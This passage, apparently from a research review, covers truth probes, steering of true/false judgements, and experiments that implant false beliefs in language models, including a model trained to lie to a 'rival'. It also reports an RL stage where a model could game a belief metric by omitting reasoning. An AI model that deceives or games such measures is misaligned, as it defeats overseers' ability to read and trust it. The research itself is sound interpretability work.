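An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. Because these are averages, 0.75 could mean that every statement moved three quarters of the way, or that three quarters of them moved all the way and the rest didn't move. The effect can reach 0.5 without the model favouring "TRUE" for any false statement. If the shift only made the two labels equally likely, PD⁻* would be 0 and the effect would be 0.8/1.6, or 0.5.

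For the reverse test, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the vector from true statements. The table gives both effects, with false-to-true first:

| Training data | Method | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of averages | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.95 |
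| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.18, 0.46 |

In the 13B model, the difference-of-averages direction for cities had a large effect on the answer and the logistic regression direction had very little, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much its direction affects the answer.

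Some of this gap may come from the size of the shift. The scaling rule makes the first method's shift μ⁺ − μ⁻, the full difference between the average true and false activations. Any other direction gets only the part of that difference that lies along it, so a direction 60 degrees away gets a shift half as long. In the 70B model, the two methods had similar effects.

*MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, replicates the main result. It reports effects of 0.88 and 0.98 for the 13B model, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97, using the direction derived from statements about cities and their negations.

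### A direction that was not trained on truth

The results for likely and unlikely text cast doubt on the claim that these shifts act on truth. A probe trained on that text classifies truth poorly, yet its difference-of-averages direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. In the 70B model, it shifted answers about false statements toward "TRUE" more effectively than the city direction did (0.68 against 0.58).

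Marks and Tegmark suggest that the strong link between truth and probability in the Spanish statements may explain this result, but they list it among the questions they couldn't answer.

The control shows that a direction's effect on the model's labels isn't enough to identify what the direction represents. The model may use probability as a cue when it labels Spanish statements, or the shift may carry a more general signal that the text is as expected. But probability is unlikely to explain all the results. The effect of 0.54 is little more than an undecided model would produce. The direction from cities and their negations did much better in both tests, even though the link between truth and probability partly cancels out in those statements.

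Negated Spanish statements would make a better test because they reverse that link. A truth direction should still push the model towards "TRUE", while a direction for probable text should have no effect or push it away from "TRUE".

### General directions, specific directions and cones

Ying and colleagues tested whether steering could improve a model's answers to 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the difference between the two answers' log probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B.

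On average, steering along directions that work in only one domain raised this difference by 0.05, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, while steering along the general directions lowered it by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer and very small where it favoured the wrong one, so steering rarely corrected a mistake.

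Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions are sums of specific ones. If so, perhaps only the specific ones affect the output. But the specific directions they tested can't be the components, because their method makes these directions perpendicular to the general ones. They also suggest that the general directions mix factual truth with sycophancy, and the questions don't test sycophancy. Consistent with this, the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm.

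The cones that Yu and colleagues found have much larger effects, reversing nearly all of the bigger models' correct answers. To check for side effects, the researchers removed the directions at every layer and token while the models followed 200 unrelated instructions, such as summarising a text. The models' predictions barely changed. The average KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes, was between 0.026 and 0.045.

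However, Yu and colleagues searched for directions with these properties, so their success shows that such directions exist, but not that the model normally uses them to represent truth. In Gemma 2 9B, the first direction in each cone had a cosine of only 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of averages, and the others were perpendicular to it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, started instead from a direction found by probing. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly, then removed the general truth direction t_G at layer 20. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, but removing it changed only 18% of the model's answers.

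They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many simpler features, to find out which parts of the direction mattered. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed about 6% of answers. Removing 16 features that were both aligned with the probe and influential on the model's answer changed 12%, but moved the probe's score less. So the features that most affect a probe's score aren't always the ones that most affect the model's answers.

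### When the probe and the answer disagree

If a model uses only some of what a probe can decode, the model's answers and the probe's will sometimes disagree. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) studied such cases in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For example, when asked whether Sting is a police officer, a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70, while a probe favoured "no". Some researchers had compared such disagreements to lying.

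The study distinguishes three kinds of disagreement. In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the model and the probe do well on different questions. In "deception", a term the researchers use without implying intent, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Most disagreements were of the first two kinds. On a set of science questions, averaging GPT-J's answers with the probe's gave 90.5% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for the model alone and 88.6% for the probe alone, so each had information the other missed.

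The comparison also favoured the probes because they were trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

Newer work suggests that some disagreements between a probe and the model's answer come from a misplaced cut-off. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO" did nearly as well, at 0.89, but this difference was always above zero, the cut-off for answering "YES".

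Moving the cut-off above zero raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe barely outperformed the model's own scores (0.989 against 0.980). Most of the information reached the output in these models, so a wrong answer was poor evidence that they hadn't used it.

This can't explain every gap. For example, Gekhman and colleagues found hidden knowledge by comparing rankings of answers, which don't depend on a cut-off. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports another kind of gap, on questions about cause and effect, which was largest when evidence in the prompt contradicted common sense. A direction in the activations matched the evidence while the answer often did not, but the direction could not be used to switch the answer.

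A probe's training data can also create an apparent disagreement, or hide one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma 2 9B to tell an ally whether a secret setting was 0 or 1 and to tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the model still represented the true value. With the ally, the true value and the answer the model was trained to give are always the same, so the first probe could have learned either. Because the prompt stated the secret value, even the second probe may have detected only a copy of it.

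### Changing a label or changing what the model relies on

In most of these interventions, the model has to classify a statement as true or false. A shift could change its answer by changing what the model believes, or only by making it more likely to agree.

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* supports the second possibility. It describes an axis in Qwen2.5-14B that separates value statements the model supports, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", from those it opposes. Scores along this axis had a correlation of 0.995 with scores along an axis for true and false claims about alphabetical order. Steering along the value axis also changed the model's answers to factual questions. The steering affected the choice between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana".

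Steering also changed the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. When steered to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h" and then gave the wrong answer. But the task had asked for a verdict, and the model was still justifying one. The paper predicts that steering would have little effect on a plain calculation such as 3 + 8, where the model doesn't have to agree or disagree with anything.

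The results from Tiwari and colleagues also look more like a change in how often the model agrees than in what it takes to be true. Removing the 16 shared features turned 12% of "True" answers into "False" but only 4% of "False" answers into "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so removing the features didn't restore the truthful answers the model had been told to avoid.

If a model relied on the truth direction more widely, changing it should affect tasks that don't ask whether a statement is true. The evidence for this is weak. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, steering changed the relative probability of factual answers by only a few per cent, whereas Marks and Tegmark could almost completely reverse a model's true/false labels. The two studies used different models and methods, so the comparison is rough. The cones' lack of side effects also suggests that the model doesn't rely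 on those directions more widely, since a model that used them to summarise a text should have done worse without them. But Yu and colleagues had selected directions that had little effect on such tasks.

A better test would shift "The city of Paris is in Japan" towards the true side and then ask which currency a visitor to Paris needs. If the model relied on the statement, "yen" should become more likely. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the model could still recall from its training that Paris uses the euro. Using a fact that appears only in the prompt, such as the arrival time of Anna's train, would avoid this problem. Shifting that statement towards the false side should make the model less likely to use the arrival time in planning when to meet her, and a random shift of the same size should not.

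## What happens inside a model that has been trained to accept a falsehood?

A probe that detects truth and a probe that detects what a model accepts give the same results on most facts. Researchers can tell the two apart by training the model to accept a claim they know is false, which a truth probe should still classify as false. Because they know which claim they tried to implant, they can also check whether the model's activations and behaviour change together.

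*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers who train a model to accept a false claim can't assume it believes the claim, and that checking an implanted belief requires essentially the same methods as checking any other. The model might accept the claim only in some contexts, or it might be playing a role. Implanted facts are therefore useful for comparing different kinds of evidence, but they don't give researchers a known belief to calibrate a probe against.

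### Four grades of falsehood and three ways to implant them

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, made this comparison with 24 claims, which they grouped by how strongly each conflicts with what a model already knows:

| Grade | Conflict with the model's knowledge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | None, because the training data end before the event | An uprising against Assad's regime in Syria failed in December 2024. |
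| Before the knowledge cutoff | Contradicts reports of a recent event | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022. |
| Subtle | Contradicts technical knowledge | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Egregious | Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

Under an inverse cube law, doubling the distance between two objects would cut the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter. Another egregious claim is that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places.

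The researchers tried three ways of implanting each claim in Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one. For editing, they used AlphaEdit to change weights in one layer and replace the correct answer with a false one, such as 450°F instead of 350°F for baking a cake. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model further on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treated the claim as true. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

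### Does the model use the claim?

The first tests measured generality, meaning whether a model uses a claim when the prompt doesn't mention it. For the claim about baking cakes at 450°F, Slocum and colleagues asked the model for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true fact, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

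Prompted and finetuned models usually relied on the implanted claim, though less often in the practical tasks when the claim was egregious. Finetuning a model to accept the inverse cube law even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Edited models often learned one detail of a claim but not its consequences.

The finetuned models had read about the claims only in English, but their answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean also reflected the claims. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on more varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. A model can therefore repeat a claim reliably without connecting it to much else.

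Events after the cutoff are a weak test of any method. Most of the real events were surprising, and the false version was that they hadn't happened, so the unmodified model often already favoured the false version.

### Does the model defend the claim?

Next, the researchers challenged the models in three ways. They used a system prompt to tell the model that it had just learned something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They asked it to find the errors in a text written as if the claim were true. They also had Claude argue against the claim in a four-turn debate with the model.

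Prompted models often dropped their false claims when challenged. One had accepted from its prompt that the Kansas amendment passed by 52% to 48%. When a user said that this answer contained a false belief and asked what it was, the model correctly replied that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. The prompt had not changed the model's weights, so the model could still give the real result.

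In debates with Claude, models finetuned on false claims mostly stood by them, and some tried to persuade Claude. In a debate about a Kansas vote, one model made up high turnout in conservative rural counties to explain the result. Only the egregious claims were fragile. For example, a model finetuned on a false inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

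In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning didn't consistently weaken the implanted claims, even when the model was told to look for contradictions. It switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may not reward models for questioning what they already accept. Models trained to question what they accept might give different results.

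The researchers also tested whether a finetuned model might only be pretending to accept a falsehood. When they told an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true, it answered direct questions as if it were, but stopped doing so when told to scrutinise its reasoning. In another experiment, they finetuned a model on conversations whose system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. Without that prompt, the model no longer accepted the claim. By contrast, when each training document began with a notice that its contents were false, the model's acceptance weakened only for the egregious claims. So training a model to pretend gives different results from training it on documents that assert the claim, even if those documents carry a warning.

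### Ordinary probes accept prompted claims too

Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on layer 35 of each modified model to see whether the activations had changed as well. They used 200 true and false answers to questions about categories, such as whether a certain airline is a company. The probe also worked on the simple statements that Marks and Tegmark wrote.

They then applied the probe to questions with two possible answers, one matching the implanted claim and one matching the original fact. They counted an implant as successful on a question only if the probe labelled the implanted answer true and the original answer false. A probe that labelled each answer independently at random would produce this result a quarter of the time.

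By this measure, both prompting and finetuning succeeded for most claims, but not the most egregious ones. This supports the view that probes detect something closer to what a model currently treats as true. The probe's labels reversed while the facts about Kansas stayed the same, so it doesn't just track truth. It also doesn't just track what the model learned in training, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged.

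For most prompted claims, the probe labelled the original fact false, although the model could often still produce that fact when challenged. A single "false" label therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost the information or will act against it in the next conversation. The probe can also give the same label to a claim that the model will drop after one objection and a claim that it will defend for four turns.

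One explanation is that the model treats the prompted claim as true, but only while nothing in the conversation counts against it. Another is that the probe detects whether an answer matches the one the model expected to give, which the prompt had supplied. The multiple-choice format makes the second explanation plausible, because the probe read the activation at the end of an answer that might be just the letter B. When the researchers wrote the answers as ordinary chat replies, the probe classified fewer of the implanted claims as true. But it also made many errors on the unmodified model in that format, so the drop is hard to interpret.

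When the researchers repeated the measurement with the instruction to scrutinise beliefs, the probe became less likely to classify claims as true, especially prompted ones. The models' behaviour changed in the same direction. Slocum and colleagues say the collapse of prompted claims indicates that the model "knows" they are false. The Kansas answer fits that description, but in other cases a model may be following the challenge instead of the original prompt.

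### A probe trained to tell implants from knowledge

An ordinary probe can classify an implanted falsehood as true even when the falsehood's representation differs from that of real knowledge along some other direction. To look for such a direction, Slocum and colleagues used finetuning to implant 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B. They also included 20 topics on which they had not finetuned the model. They trained probes on layer 15 to separate true from false statements across 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic.

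An adversarial probe learns from implanted falsehoods, correctly labelled "false", as well as from the unaltered facts used to train an ordinary probe. It will therefore use any direction that identifies the implanted falsehoods, provided that the direction also classifies ordinary facts and implanted truths correctly.

Suppose each activation has two coordinates. The first is its position along the ordinary truth direction, and the second is nonzero only for topics with an implanted falsehood.

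| Statement | Correct label | Position | Ordinary probe (1, 0) | Adversarial probe (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched topic, true version | true | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Untouched topic, false version | false | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted truth | true | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False alternative to it | false | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted falsehood | false | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Original fact that it replaced | true | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 |

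The ordinary probe misclassifies the last two rows, while the adversarial probe classifies every row correctly. If the second coordinate recorded only that a claim had appeared in the generated documents, the implanted truth would also be at (1, 1), and no probe could distinguish it from the implanted falsehood. This is why the researchers also implanted true claims.

In the real model, the adversarial probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. They detected none of the events after the knowledge cutoff, and only two of the five earlier events.

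A good detector of belief should give this result for events after the cutoff. The model's only information about those events came from the generated documents, so nothing would have led it to represent the false ones differently from true ones. The list of claims that Slocum and colleagues published even includes a real event, the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, perhaps by mistake. The model's original training data couldn't have shown whether it happened.

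The three earlier events that escaped detection are more interesting, because the training data contradict them. But an 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned all of the original facts. One of these claims is that Jedek, a language spoken in Malaysia, became extinct in 2022. Finetuning may have given the model a new belief about Jedek instead of replacing an old one.

Slocum and colleagues describe the claims that escaped detection as "linearly indiscriminable" from real knowledge. The test supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because the probe was applied to a topic absent from its training data. If the model still represented a claim about Kansas as false along a direction specific to Kansas, this probe would miss it.

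### Why a detectable difference need not be disbelief

The probe succeeds if it finds any difference that correlates with the labels, and that difference may come from how the researchers implanted the claims. For example, the documents for the false claims might have used different vocabulary. Testing on new topics and including implanted truths rules out some of these explanations, but not all.

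Finetuning leaves traces unrelated to truth. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on generated documents without mixing in the usual web pages, then compared its activations with the original model's on unrelated text. The average difference contained information about the implanted claim, and adding more of it made the model write text resembling the documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in unrelated text reduces such traces. Slocum and colleagues left out the web pages to save computing power when they implanted the 40 claims for the adversarial probe, so the traces may have been stronger there than in their main experiments.

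They also trained a version of the probe without the implanted truths, which allowed it to use any sign that a claim came from the generated documents. This version detected more of the false events before the cutoff, though it still often classified two of them as true. It again missed all the events after the cutoff.

The researchers compared the adversarial probe's direction with features from a sparse autoencoder to find out what the probe was using, and examined the 20 closest matches by hand. Some features responded to false statements about geography and history, or to conspiracy theories. One responded to impossible hypotheticals, such as a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light. Others responded to whether something was normal or conventional.

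These features point to different explanations. The features for false statements are some evidence that the model still represents the implanted claims as false. The feature for hypotheticals might mean that the model treats a claim as part of an imagined world. The features for normality suggest a quirk of the documents, which used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages. Slocum and colleagues think the probe used this quirk. But the implanted truths came from documents generated in the same way, so the quirk would help the probe tell them from the false claims only if the documents about false claims expressed more surprise.

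A capable model that knew about synthetic document finetuning might eventually use such traces itself. It could notice that a claim was connected with unusual documents and infer that the claim was probably false. But when the researchers first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing the technique, it accepted the implanted claims as readily as it did without this extra training.

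### Counting words for "false" in the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried a readout that, unlike a trained probe, doesn't need labels. They assumed that when a model repeats something it believes is false, words like "wrong" will be active in its middle layers.

Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it fits a linear map that estimates how an activation there would affect the final layer, then lists the words that the activation makes more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese falsity words, since both languages appear in the lens's output for Qwen models.

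They wanted one model that would accept any claim placed in a marked section of its prompt. To get it, they finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand claims, with each document following its own claim in that section. They then gave the model claims that it hadn't trained on. For comparison, they finetuned 25 other copies in the usual way, on one false claim each. The table shows the average number of falsity words in layers 16 to 28, just after each model had read a claim:

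| Model | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Finetuned on that one false claim | 0.006 | not reported |
| Finetuned on a different false claim | 0.324 | not reported |
| Finetuned to accept claims in the prompt | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The original model's activations distinguished false claims from true ones. After finetuning on a claim, nearly all the falsity words that the lens had found for it disappeared, and the finetuned model responded to a false claim in its prompt much as it did to a true one. The pattern was similar while the models were writing their answers. It also held when the researchers fitted a new lens to each finetuned model, so the change wasn't just a failure of the original lens.

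Differences in model and prompt may explain why the 0.534 seems to conflict with the result that ordinary probes accept prompted claims. The original Qwen model received only a bare statement of the claim, while Slocum and colleagues chose the most persuasive of 20 prompts for a different model. A fair comparison would use both methods on the same model with the same prompts.

A low count is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because training reduced falsity words in general. When Sutradhar and Roger put simple false statements in the system prompt outside the marked section, the count was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the models trained to accept claims. The count was about four fifths lower even though those models had no special reason to accept these statements. Inside the marked section, it fell almost to zero.

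Finetuning on a single falsehood can also make a model more credulous. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008 for the invented things, while models finetuned on one false claim each gave it 0.343. A model that appears to have gained one new belief may therefore also have become more likely to accept unfamiliar claims in general.

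The readout also doesn't reliably predict which claims a model will defend. Sutradhar and Roger told each model twice that it was wrong. The original model held on to false claims in 0.6% of conversations, and the model trained to accept them did so in 47%, which fits the difference in their counts of falsity words. But the trained model was no more likely to give up claims with higher counts (a correlation of 0.03).

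Other tools translate activations into sentences, which can suggest explanations that no fixed list of words would cover. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their translations sometimes include false details about the text a model is reading, though these details usually fit the text's theme. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so such tools may matter more for newer models.

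### Training against a measure of belief

The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained sometimes wrote phrases like "the provided facts state that" before using a claim, which suggests that it was following its prompt rather than drawing on its own knowledge. Their main behavioural measure, the belief rate, therefore counts a response only if it acts on the claim without citing the prompt in either the answer or the reasoning before it. After similar training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of new claims, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

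To discourage the citations, the researchers added a stage of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that is rewarded. Another model read each response, including the reasoning, and gave a reward only if the response acted on the claim and did not mention the claim's source. This raised the belief rate further, and on some tests the rate almost matched that of models finetuned on a single claim.

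But the reward in this stage was nearly the same as the measure of belief. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the stage could teach a model to stop mentioning its prompt without changing how much it believes the claim, so a high belief rate afterwards is weaker evidence of belief. In one early run, the model reached a perfect belief rate by writing almost no reasoning.

The falsity-word count was not part of the reward, so it is a more independent check. It also agreed better with behaviour after reinforcement learning, and claims with more falsity words were easier to dislodge (a correlation of −0.37). The count would probably lose this advantage if researchers rewarded models for keeping it low, because a model could learn to keep those words out of the lens's top ten while still treating the claim as false.

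## When does such a structure count as a belief?

Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt could make a model act on a false claim and an ordinary probe classify the claim as true, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. Whether such a model ever believed the claim depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Three accounts of belief

On the representational view, someone believes that Paris is in France if they have an internal representation with that content and it plays the right role in their thinking, which includes being able to draw conclusions from it and use it to work out how to get what they want. Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept something like this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). A statement's position along a truth direction could be part of such a belief, but it exists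 only while the model processes the statement, and people believe many things they aren't thinking about. If a model has a standing belief about Paris, its weights must store it, and a probe detects something more like the judgement the model makes when the subject comes up.

On the dispositional view, belief is a pattern of actual and potential behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States, becomes a tax lawyer and behaves just like his colleagues. It seems natural to say he believes tax returns are due in April, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. Someone who believes a claim tends to agree with it when asked, accept what follows from it, rely on it in making plans and be surprised if it turns out false. A probe can't detect this pattern directly, though it might help to predict untested parts of it.

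In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel defends a version of this view that includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. He expects long disagreement about whether AI systems are conscious, so he proposes the word "belief*" for the same pattern of dispositions without the conscious ones. A model might have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked and often says so when other text depends on that fact. A model that drops a claim when challenged has only some of the relevant dispositions, and Schwitzgebel treats such mixed patterns as in-between cases.

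On the interpretationist view, a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by attributing that belief to it and assuming that it acts rationally. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, points out that predictability alone isn't enough, since we can predict what a clock will do without attributing beliefs to it. The predictions have to come from treating the system as a more or less rational agent that believes what it should, given its information. For an interpretationist, a truth direction matters only if it helps to make or explain such predictions.

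### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

The criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein propose mostly reflect the representational view:

- **Accuracy:** what the probe decodes should be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs should be logically consistent, or obey the laws of probability if they come in degrees. They should stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and the method should also work on sentences built with "and", "or" and "not".
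- **Uniformity:** the same decoding method should work across subjects.
- **Use:** the model should tend to use the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, when it works out what to write.

The table applies them to a fact about a city and a false sum, with made-up results:

| Criterion | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe labels "Paris is in France" true and "37 + 15 = 54" false. | It labels both true, although the model knows where Paris is and can do the sum. |
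| Coherence | The probe gives the city fact a probability of 0.95, the sum 0.10, and the two joined with "and" 0.08. | It gives the joined statement 0.60. |
| Uniformity | A direction found with city facts puts the false sum on the false side. | The direction reverses for sums, so the false sum looks true. |
| Use | Shifting the false sum towards "true" makes the model say that $53 won't pay for a $37 item and a $15 item. | The shift changes the probe's score, but the model still says $53 is enough. |

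In the coherence example, the joined statement can't be more probable than the sum alone, which has a probability of 0.10. Its probability also can't be lower than 0.95 + 0.10 − 1 = 0.05.

Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. But the criterion applies only to questions the model could be expected to get right. Herrmann and Levinstein compare choosing these questions to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where it makes sense to start with whether there are chairs in the room and leave monetary policy for later. A small model's errors on (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) would therefore not count against a probe. A probe also would not fail if it labelled an implanted falsehood true, because the researchers had given the model reason to accept it.

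Uniformity is required partly for convenience. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it had beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. They would also allow a probe to read different layers for different sentences, as long as a general rule determined which layer. The late separation of true and false sums therefore doesn't by itself violate uniformity.

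The hardest criterion to test is whether the model uses the representation. Use is easier to test when the representation is of grammatical number. A model should predict "are" after "People", and changing its representation from plural to singular should make "is" more likely. Beliefs don't lead to such definite predictions, because an honest model and a deceptive one can write opposite things from the same belief. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest shifting the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it chooses a newspaper over an umbrella, it was probably using the representation. That choice would be stronger evidence than a change in whether it labels the sentence true or false.

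In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria using linear probes trained on the residual stream and on the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single heads. They conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief on some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which defines a mental state by the role it plays.

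The uniformity result supports this conclusion less than it may seem to, because a probe trained on varied data may only be adding together unrelated directions. The moderate coherence is a more direct problem. If a probe labels related statements inconsistently, it is unclear what the model takes to be true.

### How a verdict responds to a premise

Coherent beliefs should also respond to evidence. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten and colleagues tested whether a probe's output for a claim changes as it should when another claim comes before it. In one prompt, they ask whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. They then give two premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during winter there, and label each "correct" or "incorrect". Finally, they propose an answer for the probe to assess.

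The table shows the average probabilities from a logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B, trained on questions without premises:

| Before the proposed answer | Answers the premises support | Answers they contradict |
|---|---|---|
| No premises | 0.50 (average for all answers) | 0.50 (average for all answers) |
| Premises labelled correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Premises labelled incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

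Relevant premises moved the probe's probability in the right direction, but irrelevant text moved it about as much, though not always in the same direction. Unrelated premises typically shifted the probability 0.90 times as much as the relevant ones, and strings of random characters shifted it 1.04 times as much. If the relevant premises raised the probability by 0.28, an unrelated premise would typically change it by about 0.25. Training the probe on prompts with premises reduced these ratios to 0.58 and 0.52, which is still a lot for text that has no bearing on the answer.

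The sensitivity to irrelevant text comes partly from the model, not only from the probe. The model's choice between the words "correct" and "incorrect" was about as sensitive as the probe, with ratios of 0.90 and 0.96. All four models that Schouten and colleagues tested had only 7 or 13 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

When the prompt labels a true premise "incorrect", a model could reasonably accept the label and stop treating the premise as support, or it could rely on its own knowledge and ignore the label, since New York is in the northern hemisphere regardless of the label. The average of 0.59 is closer to the first response, because the label removed most of the support.

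The probe did worse on claims about pictures that the model could not see, such as "The children are wet" after "Four children are playing in some water". A probe trained with premises gave supported claims an average probability of 0.90 when the prompt labelled the description correct, and 0.81 when it labelled the description incorrect. Without a description, the average for all claims was 0.51. The model had no other information about the pictures, so the label should have made much more difference. The probe may have been responding to the mention of water more than to whether the prompt labelled the description correct.

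Schouten and colleagues also shifted the 13-billion-parameter model's activations for affirmed premises towards "false". The probe's scores fell by up to about ten percentage points for supported answers and rose for contradicted ones. So a premise's position along the direction affects the positions of later claims, which is some evidence that the model uses the direction for more than classifying the premise itself. But they measured the effect with the same kind of probe rather than in what the model wrote.

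### Can one degree of belief predict many answers?

An interpretationist would begin with a model's behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one hidden number could predict a model's answers to many questions about the same case. The cases involved uncertainty about whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

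For each of 500 cases of each kind, they gave the model 16 separate prompts. Some asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision, offered a bet or specified the costs of different mistakes. The hidden number, z, represents the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder assume that

log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of z

They fit α and β separately for each prompt and require β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes acting more likely. Suppose a bet is worth taking if the event has a probability above one third. With β = 3 and α = 2.08, a model takes the bet half the time if its degree of belief z is one third, 89% of the time if z is 0.5, and only 11% of the time if z is 0.2.

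Smolin and Wilder inferred a hidden number, z, from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably help. The predictions for these models were also accurate on a kind of case not used to fit the formula. For the best models, asking for a probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers.

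Less capable models were much harder to predict. They also changed their decisions when Smolin and Wilder reworded the same choice, often acting only at a higher probability if the prompt described it as a bet. These effects were largely absent in the strongest model.

This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models helps predict their behaviour, at least in decisions about a single uncertain fact. But a simple program that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would also be predictable from one number. The models' success across medicine, games and social science makes them less like such a program. Still, Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and deny that models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder also did not examine activations. Comparing z with a truth probe's score for "this player is the werewolf" would show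 whether the two methods detect the same thing.

### Inconsistent bets, reasons and commitments

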